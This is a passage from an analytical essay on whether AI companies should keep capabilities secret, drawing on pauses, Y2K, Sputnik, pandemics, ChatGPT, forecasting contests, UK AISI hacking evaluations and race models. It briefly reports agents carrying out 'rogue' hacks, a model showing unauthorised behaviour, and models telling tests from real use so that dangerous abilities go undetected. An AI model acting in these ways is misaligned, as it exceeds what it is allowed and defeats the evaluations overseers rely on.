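Delaying release widens the gap between a company's internal and public models, but the gap mostly stops growing if the company also stops training. A long pause can still create its own overhang, because the company's researchers may find better methods in the meantime and any chips it buys will be ready when training resumes.

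In mid-August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By 2 September, it had revealed a temporary pause in some advanced training (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models and postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The new version was more persistent at its tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Associated Press that it "didn't quite meet the bar" because the company had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

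These pauses are some evidence that racing companies can become cautious, which Alexander doubted. But OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and a company with close rivals can't pause often without falling behind.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

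The proposal applies the idea of gradual steps to building AI as well as releasing it. It is closer than the 2023 statement to Alexander's plan of releasing a system and then waiting, but it would make companies wait only for safeguards, while Alexander also wanted them to wait for society to adapt. The proposal could still produce jumps, because companies waiting at one limit could keep buying chips and collecting secret methods, then reach the next limit very quickly once the first was loosened. The size of the jump would depend mostly on how far apart the limits were.

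## Does seeing progress lead to better preparation?

The case for gradual release depends on the assumption that people will prepare for a system they see coming. So does the fourth premise of the argument about secrecy, that a sudden arrival leaves society worse prepared than a gradual one. But people have ignored many clear warnings, and some lasting public programmes began in response to a shock.

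### Five steps from information to preparation

Visible progress leads to better preparation only if several things happen in turn. Somebody has to produce the information, such as a test score for an unreleased model. The people who could act on it have to notice it and believe it. They then need the means to act, which usually include money, authority and a remedy that works, and they have to finish in time.

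Openness directly affects only the first step. Suppose the other four steps each succeed 80% of the time. If the information always exists, it leads to preparation 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. If it exists only half the time, preparation follows about 20% of the time, so full openness adds about 20 percentage points. If the other four steps each succeed only half the time, the same openness adds about three points. The steps aren't really independent, because people who can't act have little reason to pay attention, but the example shows why openness might matter a great deal for one danger and hardly at all for another.

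The first step can fail even when a company hides nothing. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. Officials also miss information when it is in a long technical document that none of them reads.

Officials are sometimes right to doubt striking evidence about AI, because some of it turns out to be wrong. For example, *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) originally cited a study of AI in materials research that MIT later disowned.

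Officials who do believe the evidence face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed. Waiting also uses up time needed for the last step.

### The year 2000, Sputnik and pandemics

Some older cases show what people did with a warning, or without one.

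| Case | Warning | Preparation beforehand | Response afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-2000 computer problem | Clear, with a fixed date | About $100 billion of repairs in the United States | Little needed |
| Covid-19 in the United States | Repeated, with no date | About $6 billion in 2005–06, then dwindling stocks | Emergency spending, vaccines within a year |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Known to officials, a shock to the public | A small satellite programme | Two new agencies and an education law within a year |
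| MERS in South Korea, 2015 | Little public attention | Poor | Faster approval of tests, which helped in 2020 |

The year-2000 problem arose because programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read 00 as 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about it in 1971, but hardly anyone acted. Peter de Jager's article "Doomsday 2000" reached a wider audience in 1993. President Clinton set up a council to coordinate repairs in February 1998, and in October Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act. The law limited companies' liability for what they said in good faith about their readiness, which removed one reason for secrecy without requiring anyone to publish their code. The Commerce Department estimated American spending on the problem at about $100 billion, and little went wrong when the date came.

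All five steps worked, but the conditions were unusually good. Everyone knew the deadline, companies controlled the faulty software, and programmers knew how to repair it. Even so, nobody knows how much of the spending was necessary. Italy and Russia started late, spent far less and also had few serious failures. They may have relied less on computers, or benefited from repairs that foreign suppliers had already made, or found it cheaper to fix things as they broke.

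The warnings about pandemics were at least as official. In November 2005, while bird flu was spreading in Asia, President Bush announced a national strategy for pandemic influenza, and Congress provided about $6 billion over the following months. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, the government gave out about 85 million N95 masks from the national stockpile and never replaced most of them. From January to August 2019, American officials rehearsed their response to an imagined flu pandemic that started in China and killed 586,000 Americans. That October, a new index of health security ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness. When Covid-19 arrived a few months later, the stockpile held roughly 12 million N95 masks.

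Officials had the information and many believed it, but they kept putting more immediate needs first because nobody knew when a pandemic would come. The warnings still helped. Scientists who had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS and MERS outbreaks already knew which viral protein to target and how to stabilise it. This is partly why vaccines were ready within a year.

The United States made major policy changes after the shock of Sputnik, despite earlier warnings. The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit on 4 October 1957. It had announced its plans two years earlier, and a RAND study had predicted in 1946 that the first satellite would affect the world about as much as the atomic bomb had, but the launch still stunned the American public. The government founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency in February 1958, and Congress passed the law creating NASA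 in July. In September, after years of rejecting broader bills for federal school aid, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans and for teaching in science, mathematics and languages.

The same shock also added to fears of a "missile gap" that did not exist. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles, fewer than the United States had.

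South Korea made better use of a shock. MERS, a coronavirus disease, infected 186 people there in 2015 and killed 38. The government then changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. It approved its first Covid-19 test on 4 February 2020, when the country had 16 known cases.

These cases can't establish whether warnings or shocks work better. People remember Sputnik because it led to so much, and they forget the shocks that led to nothing. The dangers were also very different. A computer fault with a known repair is easier to prepare for than a new virus, however much warning people get, and Sputnik harmed nobody, so the United States had years to respond. The cases do suggest that a deadline and a known remedy matter at least as much as the warning.

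### Two years after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, little of the underlying technology was new. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020, and the model behind ChatGPT had finished training early in 2022. Most of the information therefore existed before the shock, and a free website with a chat window made people notice it.

Schools reacted within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Los Angeles blocked it on school networks in December 2022, and New York City followed in January. New York reversed its decision in May 2023, and the head of its schools admitted that the early fear had been knee-jerk. A UNESCO survey of more than 450 schools and universities around that time found that fewer than 10% had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI. Training for teachers came later. In RAND's surveys, 23% of American school districts had trained teachers to use AI by autumn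 2023, and 48% had done so by autumn 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's release.

The cause of governments' responses is harder to identify, because GPT-4 and a widely publicised letter calling for a pause in AI development both appeared in March 2023.

| Response | Dates | Link to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority halts ChatGPT | Late March to late April 2023 | Direct |
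| China's rules on generative AI | Draft in April 2023, in force that August | Probably strong |
| Britain's AI taskforce, later the AI Safety Institute | April and November 2023 | Strong |
| American executive order on AI | October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Strong, though officials had begun earlier work |
| European Union's AI Act | Proposed April 2021, in force August 2024 | Partial |

The European bill was proposed more than a year before ChatGPT launched. The member states had agreed on provisions for general-purpose AI by 6 December 2022, six days after the launch, too soon for ChatGPT to have been the cause. ChatGPT's influence is more visible in the duties that legislators added during 2023 for developers of the largest models. They could add these quickly because the bill was already under negotiation. The American Congress had no such bill and passed no comprehensive law on AI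 in those two years.

Several of the longest-lasting responses produce information. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still tests new models, and governments at the summit Britain hosted in November 2023 commissioned the scientific report by Bengio and colleagues. By contrast, Italy lifted its ban after four weeks, and an incoming president revoked the executive order, including its requirement that companies report their largest training runs. According to Bengio and colleagues, most measures for managing AI risks were still voluntary in early 2026. The shock of ChatGPT improved the first two steps, since more officials now watch AI and have better evidence, but it improved their ability to act much less.

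### What forecasters made of public results

Forecasting contests test whether close observers can make accurate predictions from public information. In mid-2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict the best score by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%.

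Google announced Minerva on 30 June, the last day that counted for the forecast. Until then the best published score was 6.9%, so someone who checked the public record a week before the deadline would have thought the forecasters too optimistic. Google's staff already had the model. Hidden progress therefore explains only a small part of the error, since a longer-range forecast should have allowed for such a result anyway.

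The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what actually happened in AI.

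| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture directly from the air was 32 times too high. Individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, although the institute notes that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which suit such an algorithm.

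Forecasters have since improved. After the surprise of 2022, Steinhardt made new predictions for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the true MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, so progress was close to what he expected. The crowd on Metaculus made very similar forecasts. But a group of superforecasters on Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks but too low on companies' revenue.

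So forecasts improved while companies became more secretive about their methods. Published test scores seem to be enough for a decent forecast one year ahead, at least for people who have learned from an earlier mistake. Longer forecasts are harder because the trend can change, as Cotra found in early 2026.

### Network tests that stopped being hard

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured AI models' hacking ability since 2023 and publishes its results. If public measurement made progress feel gradual, progress in AI hacking should feel gradual.

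In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview could not complete a second network, "Cooling Tower".

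By May a newer version of the same model had solved the first network in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. AISI noted that its estimate of the frontier had changed without a new model release.

Progress was also faster than AISI had expected. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow to about 2.8 times its starting value at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second, so a plan based on the November estimate would have allowed for less than half the growth. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all of the longest tasks on every attempt, so those tasks could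 no longer measure how capable it was.

AISI had meanwhile been building harder networks. It spent five months on Zero Energy, which follows many recommended security practices and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) counts 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, typically taking about 15 hours and costing $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

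Secrecy doesn't explain that surprise very well, because AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The time needed to build the test explains some of it. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of about 2.1 in five months, or about 2.6 with METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months. A test with tasks twice as long as the best current model can complete may therefore be out of date by the time it is ready.

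The scoring also exaggerated the jump. A model either takes over Zero Energy or fails, so improvement in many separate skills can look like a leap from nothing to complete success. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on a range of challenges. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group. That is very fast progress, but GPT-5.6 Sol already had some success in the other three groups. Publishing partial scores would have given more warning than reporting only whether a model won.

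The result also overstates the danger to a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

### From warning to attack

Hacking is also the field where it is easiest to check how people responded to a warning. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence. It added, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

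Software makers fixed flaws at record rates over the following months, and as of September nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But by 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

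The NCSC said the attackers relied on hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The models were neither secret nor especially advanced. The victims had been publicly warned, and the remedy was known. AISI had recommended prompt updates and strict access controls in April, yet many organisations were still not taking basic precautions.

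The two groups may have responded so differently to the same warning because software companies have security teams whose job is to fix flaws, while an ordinary business may have nobody with the time to install the fixes. The warning may not have caused the record patching, though, because AI also made flaws easier to find. Horne credited it with helping people find and fix them faster than ever. The backlog of flaws from Project Glasswing suggests that even programmers who want to fix flaws can fall behind.

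Defenders are also slower to adopt new tools. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that they can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. More warning time would narrow that gap only if organisations used the time to remove the obstacles to adopting AI.

### Progress that ordinary users can't see

Progress gets harder to notice as AI improves. When a chatbot could barely write a paragraph, anyone could tell that the next version was better. In January 2025 Lovely argued that progress was becoming invisible to most people because more and more of it was in work they never do, such as answering graduate-level science questions or fixing faults in large programs. In about a year, the best score on a test of real programming problems had risen from 4.4% to about 72%, while everyday users still saw chatbots that couldn't count the letters in "strawberry".

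OpenAI had publicly announced o3, the model with that score, and its results on 20 December 2024. But many big news sites didn't mention the results, and around that time several major outlets ran headlines suggesting that progress was slowing. Even someone who followed the field for a living could misjudge it. In *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, Lovely admits wrongly claiming in June 2024 that AI had improved only marginally since GPT-4.

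The forecasting survey for 2025 provides similar evidence. Forecasters predicted the year's benchmark scores fairly accurately, but they expected AI to become a bigger issue for the public than it did.

The claim has limits, because people could learn from a newspaper that an AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without understanding the proof, and legislators rely on advisers for most technical subjects. But what they learn then depends on which results journalists and companies choose to publicise.

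### Whether people need a shock

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the fourth premise. They argue that gradual progress makes each new system seem normal, so no single release gives politicians a reason to act now instead of waiting for the next one, whereas a jump would force them to decide whether to act. Lovely describes a common view, among both supporters and opponents of regulation, that the American government won't impose binding rules until an incident, often called a "warning shot", spurs it to act.

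Opinion polls fit this view fairly well. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, after the shock of ChatGPT. In June 2025 it was about the same, at 50%, even though AI had improved enormously in those two years.

The usual reply is that shocks provoke hurried action. New York City's schools reversed their ban on ChatGPT within five months, and fears of a missile gap encouraged the United States to arm against a Soviet lead that didn't exist. Preparation prompted by a scare can also lapse once the scare passes. The United States did not fully replenish its national stock of masks after the 2009 flu pandemic.

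Neither side explains why some fast responses lasted. NASA grew out of an aeronautics agency that had existed since 1915. The 1958 education law funded causes that officials and members of Congress had promoted for years. The European Union could add rules for large AI models because it had already spent two years on a bill. In each case, people had done slow preparatory work before a shock led enough legislators to vote for action. Gradual, visible progress gives specialists time to do that work even if the public ignores it. A jump out of complete secrecy would create the same urgency without the plans. This supports the fourth premise, though in a weaker form than its defenders usually claim, because visible progress alone has often led to plans that nobody carried out.

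South Korea had no such plan in 2015, and its experience with MERS helped only because the next outbreak came five years later. A country can learn from a shock if it survives the first one and has time to prepare before the second. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons would double almost 17 times in five years.

However, a warning shot doesn't have to hurt anyone. Lovely counts credible demonstrations of dangerous abilities as warning shots, and the Zero Energy test was such a demonstration. The NCSC responded within about a day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations that frontier models had changed the risks they faced. AISI had finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, a few days before OpenAI launched it, but published the results about two weeks after the launch. An earlier announcement would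 have given defenders a little more time without revealing how OpenAI built the model.

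## How public demonstrations speed up rivals

An earlier announcement about GPT-6.2 Astra would have reached OpenAI's competitors as well as network defenders. The fifth premise of the argument about secrecy is that openness would keep progress visible with acceptable downsides. One possible downside is that competitors work faster or less carefully once they see what a leading company can do.

Suppose a careful developer needs six months for safety work, as in Bostrom's argument for secrecy, and is eight months ahead of a careless rival. If an announcement saves the rival three months, the lead shrinks to five months, which is too short for that work. If it saves only one month, the remaining seven months are enough. The harm from openness therefore depends partly on how much time rivals gain, which is little if they already knew what was announced.

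### What a rival learns

A demonstration proves that something can be done, which matters most when people had doubted it. GCHQ's cryptographers, for example, once doubted that encryption was possible without a shared key. Bostrom points out that a company can profit from being the first to know, even if only briefly, that an important technology has become feasible. An announcement ends that advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states competing to build superintelligence and finds that they have more reason to race if they are certain it can be built. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither state is sure that anyone can win.

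Rivals can also learn roughly what a capability costs. DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo listed the number of chips it ran on, and the price of a commercial model suggests what it costs to run, unless the company is selling at a loss. Unlike a test score, a popular product also shows that customers want the capability.

A public demonstration can influence a rival's research direction, spending and release dates. A hint about which approach worked may save months of failed experiments, and proof of demand helps a company raise money for chips. A competitor's launch may also lead a company to release something it has already built. Releasing earlier doesn't improve the technology, and it can mean less testing.

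### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many people trace the plan to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol sixteen months earlier, which they call China's "Sputnik moment".

Two professors who advised the government on AI made this comparison in 2017. They said that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound impact on Chinese politicians and that AlphaGo had prepared the way for new funding, according to AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030*. In his book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee emphasises AlphaGo's later match against Ke Jie in May 2017, and notes that the plan appeared less than two months after it. But that match can't have started the plan, because the central authorities had approved the drafting by July 2016, according to the defence analyst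 Elsa Kania's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (The Diplomat, 2018).

The match against Lee Sedol is a more plausible cause, since the approval came within four months of it. Kania thinks the match helped prompt the decision, but only "in part". In 2015, the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu had proposed a state-funded "China Brain" programme, which the eventual plan resembled. A member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering had already led research on an AI strategy. The Obama administration published its own AI plans in 2016, which added to the impression that the United States was ahead.

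In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) accepts that AlphaGo's victory was a turning point but calls it a myth that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan. Companies and local governments were already making plans, and the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) emphasise domestic motives, such as the cost of health care for an ageing population and a science ministry's wish to stay relevant. They don't mention AlphaGo, though they write more about the plan's contents than its origins.

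The government's list of priorities is also evidence against a sudden awakening. In the summer of 2016, months after the match, it announced 15 scientific "megaprojects", none of them on AI. It added AI as a sixteenth only in February 2017. By contrast, the United States founded a new research agency within four months of Sputnik's launch.

The effect on private investment is just as hard to isolate. Lee reports that Chinese investors provided 48% of the world's AI venture funding in 2017 and describes this as a response to the plan, but the plan came out more than halfway through that year. According to Ding, more Chinese AI companies started in 2014–2016 than in all earlier years combined, and they attracted more investment, so the boom began before AlphaGo could have had much influence. AlphaGo probably brought more money and political attention to a plan that was coming anyway, but nobody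 has shown how much it sped things up.

The government's advisers credited the match rather than the *Nature* paper that had explained AlphaGo's methods two months earlier. A famous player's defeat in front of millions seems to have impressed politicians more than a technical paper did, so a company might be able to report its progress in a paper without provoking the same reaction.

### ChatGPT and Google's code red

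When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, which a few outsiders had tried, so its engineers knew a fluent chatbot was possible. ChatGPT's release showed Google's executives that the public wanted a chatbot even if it made mistakes, and that it might threaten Google's search business.

Google responded quickly to ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red", and the company reassigned teams to AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. A New York Times article carried by Khaleej Times reported that Google's founders, who had largely withdrawn from daily business, returned for strategy meetings. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023. Some were probably in development before ChatGPT launched, because less than two weeks after the launch a review council discussed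 products already due in May.

The article also gives unusually direct evidence that a demonstration led a competitor to become less careful. Google created a fast-track process, the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them more quickly. A slide presentation said the company would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing AI. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for the new search chatbot, but Google set a lower bar for other products. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described similar pressure at Meta, where employees shared memos urging faster approval of AI products.

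In 2025 Pichai said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, so on his account ChatGPT moved the launch by a few months at most. He has an obvious reason to play down how far a smaller company had overtaken his own, but his account is supported by the fact that Google had already built LaMDA.

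His explanations also suggest that ChatGPT showed people would accept a product Google had considered too risky to release. In a 2026 interview reported by PPC Land, he said that the version of LaMDA he had seen inside the company was more toxic and that Google may have had a higher bar for releasing products. According to NDTV, he also said he was excited when ChatGPT launched because he "knew the window had shifted".

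Announcing test scores could not have shown what users would tolerate, because that takes a product with many users. Part of the harm in this case therefore came from releasing a product rather than from openness about what a model could do. The effect on spending, which Mowshowitz regards as the start of a race, may have been larger than the effect on release dates.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

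OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is a better test of the fifth premise, because OpenAI announced what the model could do but kept most of the method secret. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and would place among the top 500 students in the United States in a qualifier for the mathematics olympiad. OpenAI chose not to show users the model's full reasoning. *o1* (2024), a guide to the model, quotes OpenAI's reasons, which include "competitive advantage", user experience and the wish to monitor the model's reasoning.

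Along with the scores, OpenAI reported that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason step by step before answering, and that results kept improving with more of this training and more time to think. Competitors could therefore learn which approach had worked and that using more computation would improve the results, but they still had to work out how to do the training.

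DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1, and released R1 in January 2025. It had already published a mathematics model in February 2024, trained with a reinforcement learning technique that it later used for R1. The goal of combining language models with AlphaGo-style learning was also publicly known. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, the introduction to an interview, calls this combination a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories.

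The timing suggests that the announcement helped DeepSeek. No competitor is known to have matched o1's method in the ten months or more that OpenAI kept it secret, yet DeepSeek had something similar ten weeks after the launch. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek already had most of the tools and learned from the announcement that this approach was worth a large training run. But its own research may have been about to succeed anyway, or it may have learned by distilling OpenAI's models, as OpenAI has alleged. If the hint about reinforcement learning mattered most, OpenAI could have given away less by publishing the scores without it.

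### Two later cases

In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI declared its own code red. According to Goldman, Altman told employees that OpenAI would put more resources into ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising. He also said that a new reasoning model, due out the following week, beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. The company must have built most of that model before Gemini 3 came out, so the competition changed OpenAI's priorities more than its research. Goldman doesn't mention any cuts to safety testing.

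Public announcements had even less chance to affect research in the October 2026 refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because Anthropic already had its algorithm when OpenAI announced its result. The announcement could at most have influenced how Anthropic finished the work and when it published.

| Demonstration | What the rival already had | Probable effect on the rival |
|---|---|---|
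| AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Proposals and early research for a Chinese AI strategy | More money and political attention, perhaps an earlier plan |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | LaMDA, which a few outsiders could use | Faster safety reviews, more spending, a launch at most a few months earlier |
| o1, September 2024 | A mathematics model trained with reinforcement learning | A clearer research direction, with an unknown saving of time |
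| Gemini 3, November 2025 | An unreleased model that did better in OpenAI's tests | More resources for ChatGPT |
| OpenAI's refutation, October 2026 | The central algorithm for its own refutation | At most an earlier publication |

In most of these cases, the rival was already working on the capability before the demonstration. But these are all famous cases in which a rival responded quickly, which usually means it was already close. A developer further behind might learn more from a demonstration but would also need longer to use what it learned.

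### A race in which ignorance is safest

Information about rivals can make a race more dangerous even if it doesn't speed up anyone's research, because it can change how much risk each competitor accepts. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this effect mathematically.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. Its system then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

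A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system works, and every team gets 0 after a disaster. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is their "enmity", or how much they mind losing. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

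If two teams with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1 don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/2, or half a percentage point. But if it wins, its system is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster. Since it wins about half the time, the added risk of disaster is also about half a point, which cancels the gain. So neither team has a reason to cut safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

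If each team knows only its own capability, the equilibrium is *s* = *x*/2. A weak team cuts its precautions because it will probably lose otherwise, while a strong team can be more careful.

If both teams' capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. The weaker team will drop its precautions almost entirely if that lets it win, because at *e* = 1 it loses nothing by taking the risk. The stronger team has to beat a rival that takes no precautions, so it can take only as many as its lead allows. With capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, the stronger team chooses *s* = 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If it had known only its own capability, it would have chosen *s* = 0.6, and the risk would have been 40%.

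| What the teams know | Risk with capabilities 1.2 and 1.0 | Risk with capabilities 1.8 and 0.4 | Average risk over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 40% | 10% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 80% | 0% | 42% |

Public information makes the race more dangerous when the teams are close, but safer when one team is far ahead, because the leader can see that it has time for every precaution. Three quarters of the time in this example, the gap is less than 1, so public information makes the race more dangerous on average.

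The result depends on how much the teams mind losing and how widely their capabilities vary. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 0.5, the average risk is 50% if the teams know nothing, 78% if each knows only its own capability, and 67% if they know both, so publishing capabilities is safer than keeping them private. Complete ignorance is safest in both examples, but an AI company that tests its own systems can't be completely ignorant. In practice it can only choose whether to publish what it learns, and keeping that information private is not always safer in this model.

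### When luck matters

The model also assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. A team that leads by *d* points wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, a 77% chance if it is 6, and a 98% chance if it is 20.

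When luck matters a lot, cutting safety improves a team's chances only slightly, so even close rivals have less reason to do it. In one example with high enmity, public information was more dangerous than private information when *m* was above about 6, and safer when *m* was below that.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when people know how effort turns into results, such as when a technology is a new version of an existing one. That probably describes scaling up a known training method better than searching for a new method. If so, public scores would be riskiest when closely matched companies all know what to do next.

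People may also react to information differently from the calculating teams in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices added to a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

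Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, with the odds rising by roughly 80% in the fullest analysis. Those who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. This is a reason to doubt the Armstrong model's reassuring result that a visible gap makes everyone safer, because a laggard who still hopes to catch up may become more reckless after seeing the leader's score.

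The evidence is tentative. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the size of the risk and participants' attitudes to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. The researchers found the other patterns in later exploratory analyses. Participants also always knew what their opponent had done, so the experiment can't show whether they would have behaved more safely without that information.

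### What rivals imagine when they can't see

A company that hides its progress can't stop rivals from guessing at it, and they may overestimate it. The United States developed the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to study such weapons, later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

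Emery-Xu and colleagues make a similar argument about the supposed missile gap. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the paper's count, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four by the time the United States learned the truth in 1961. Reliable information might have eased American fears earlier. But the United States kept building after 1961 and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so mistaken fear can't have been the only reason for the build-up.

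Secrecy can also prevent a race. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that hiding its progress kept rivals from trying to match it. These historical cases illustrate their model but don't test it, because the countries differed in many other ways.

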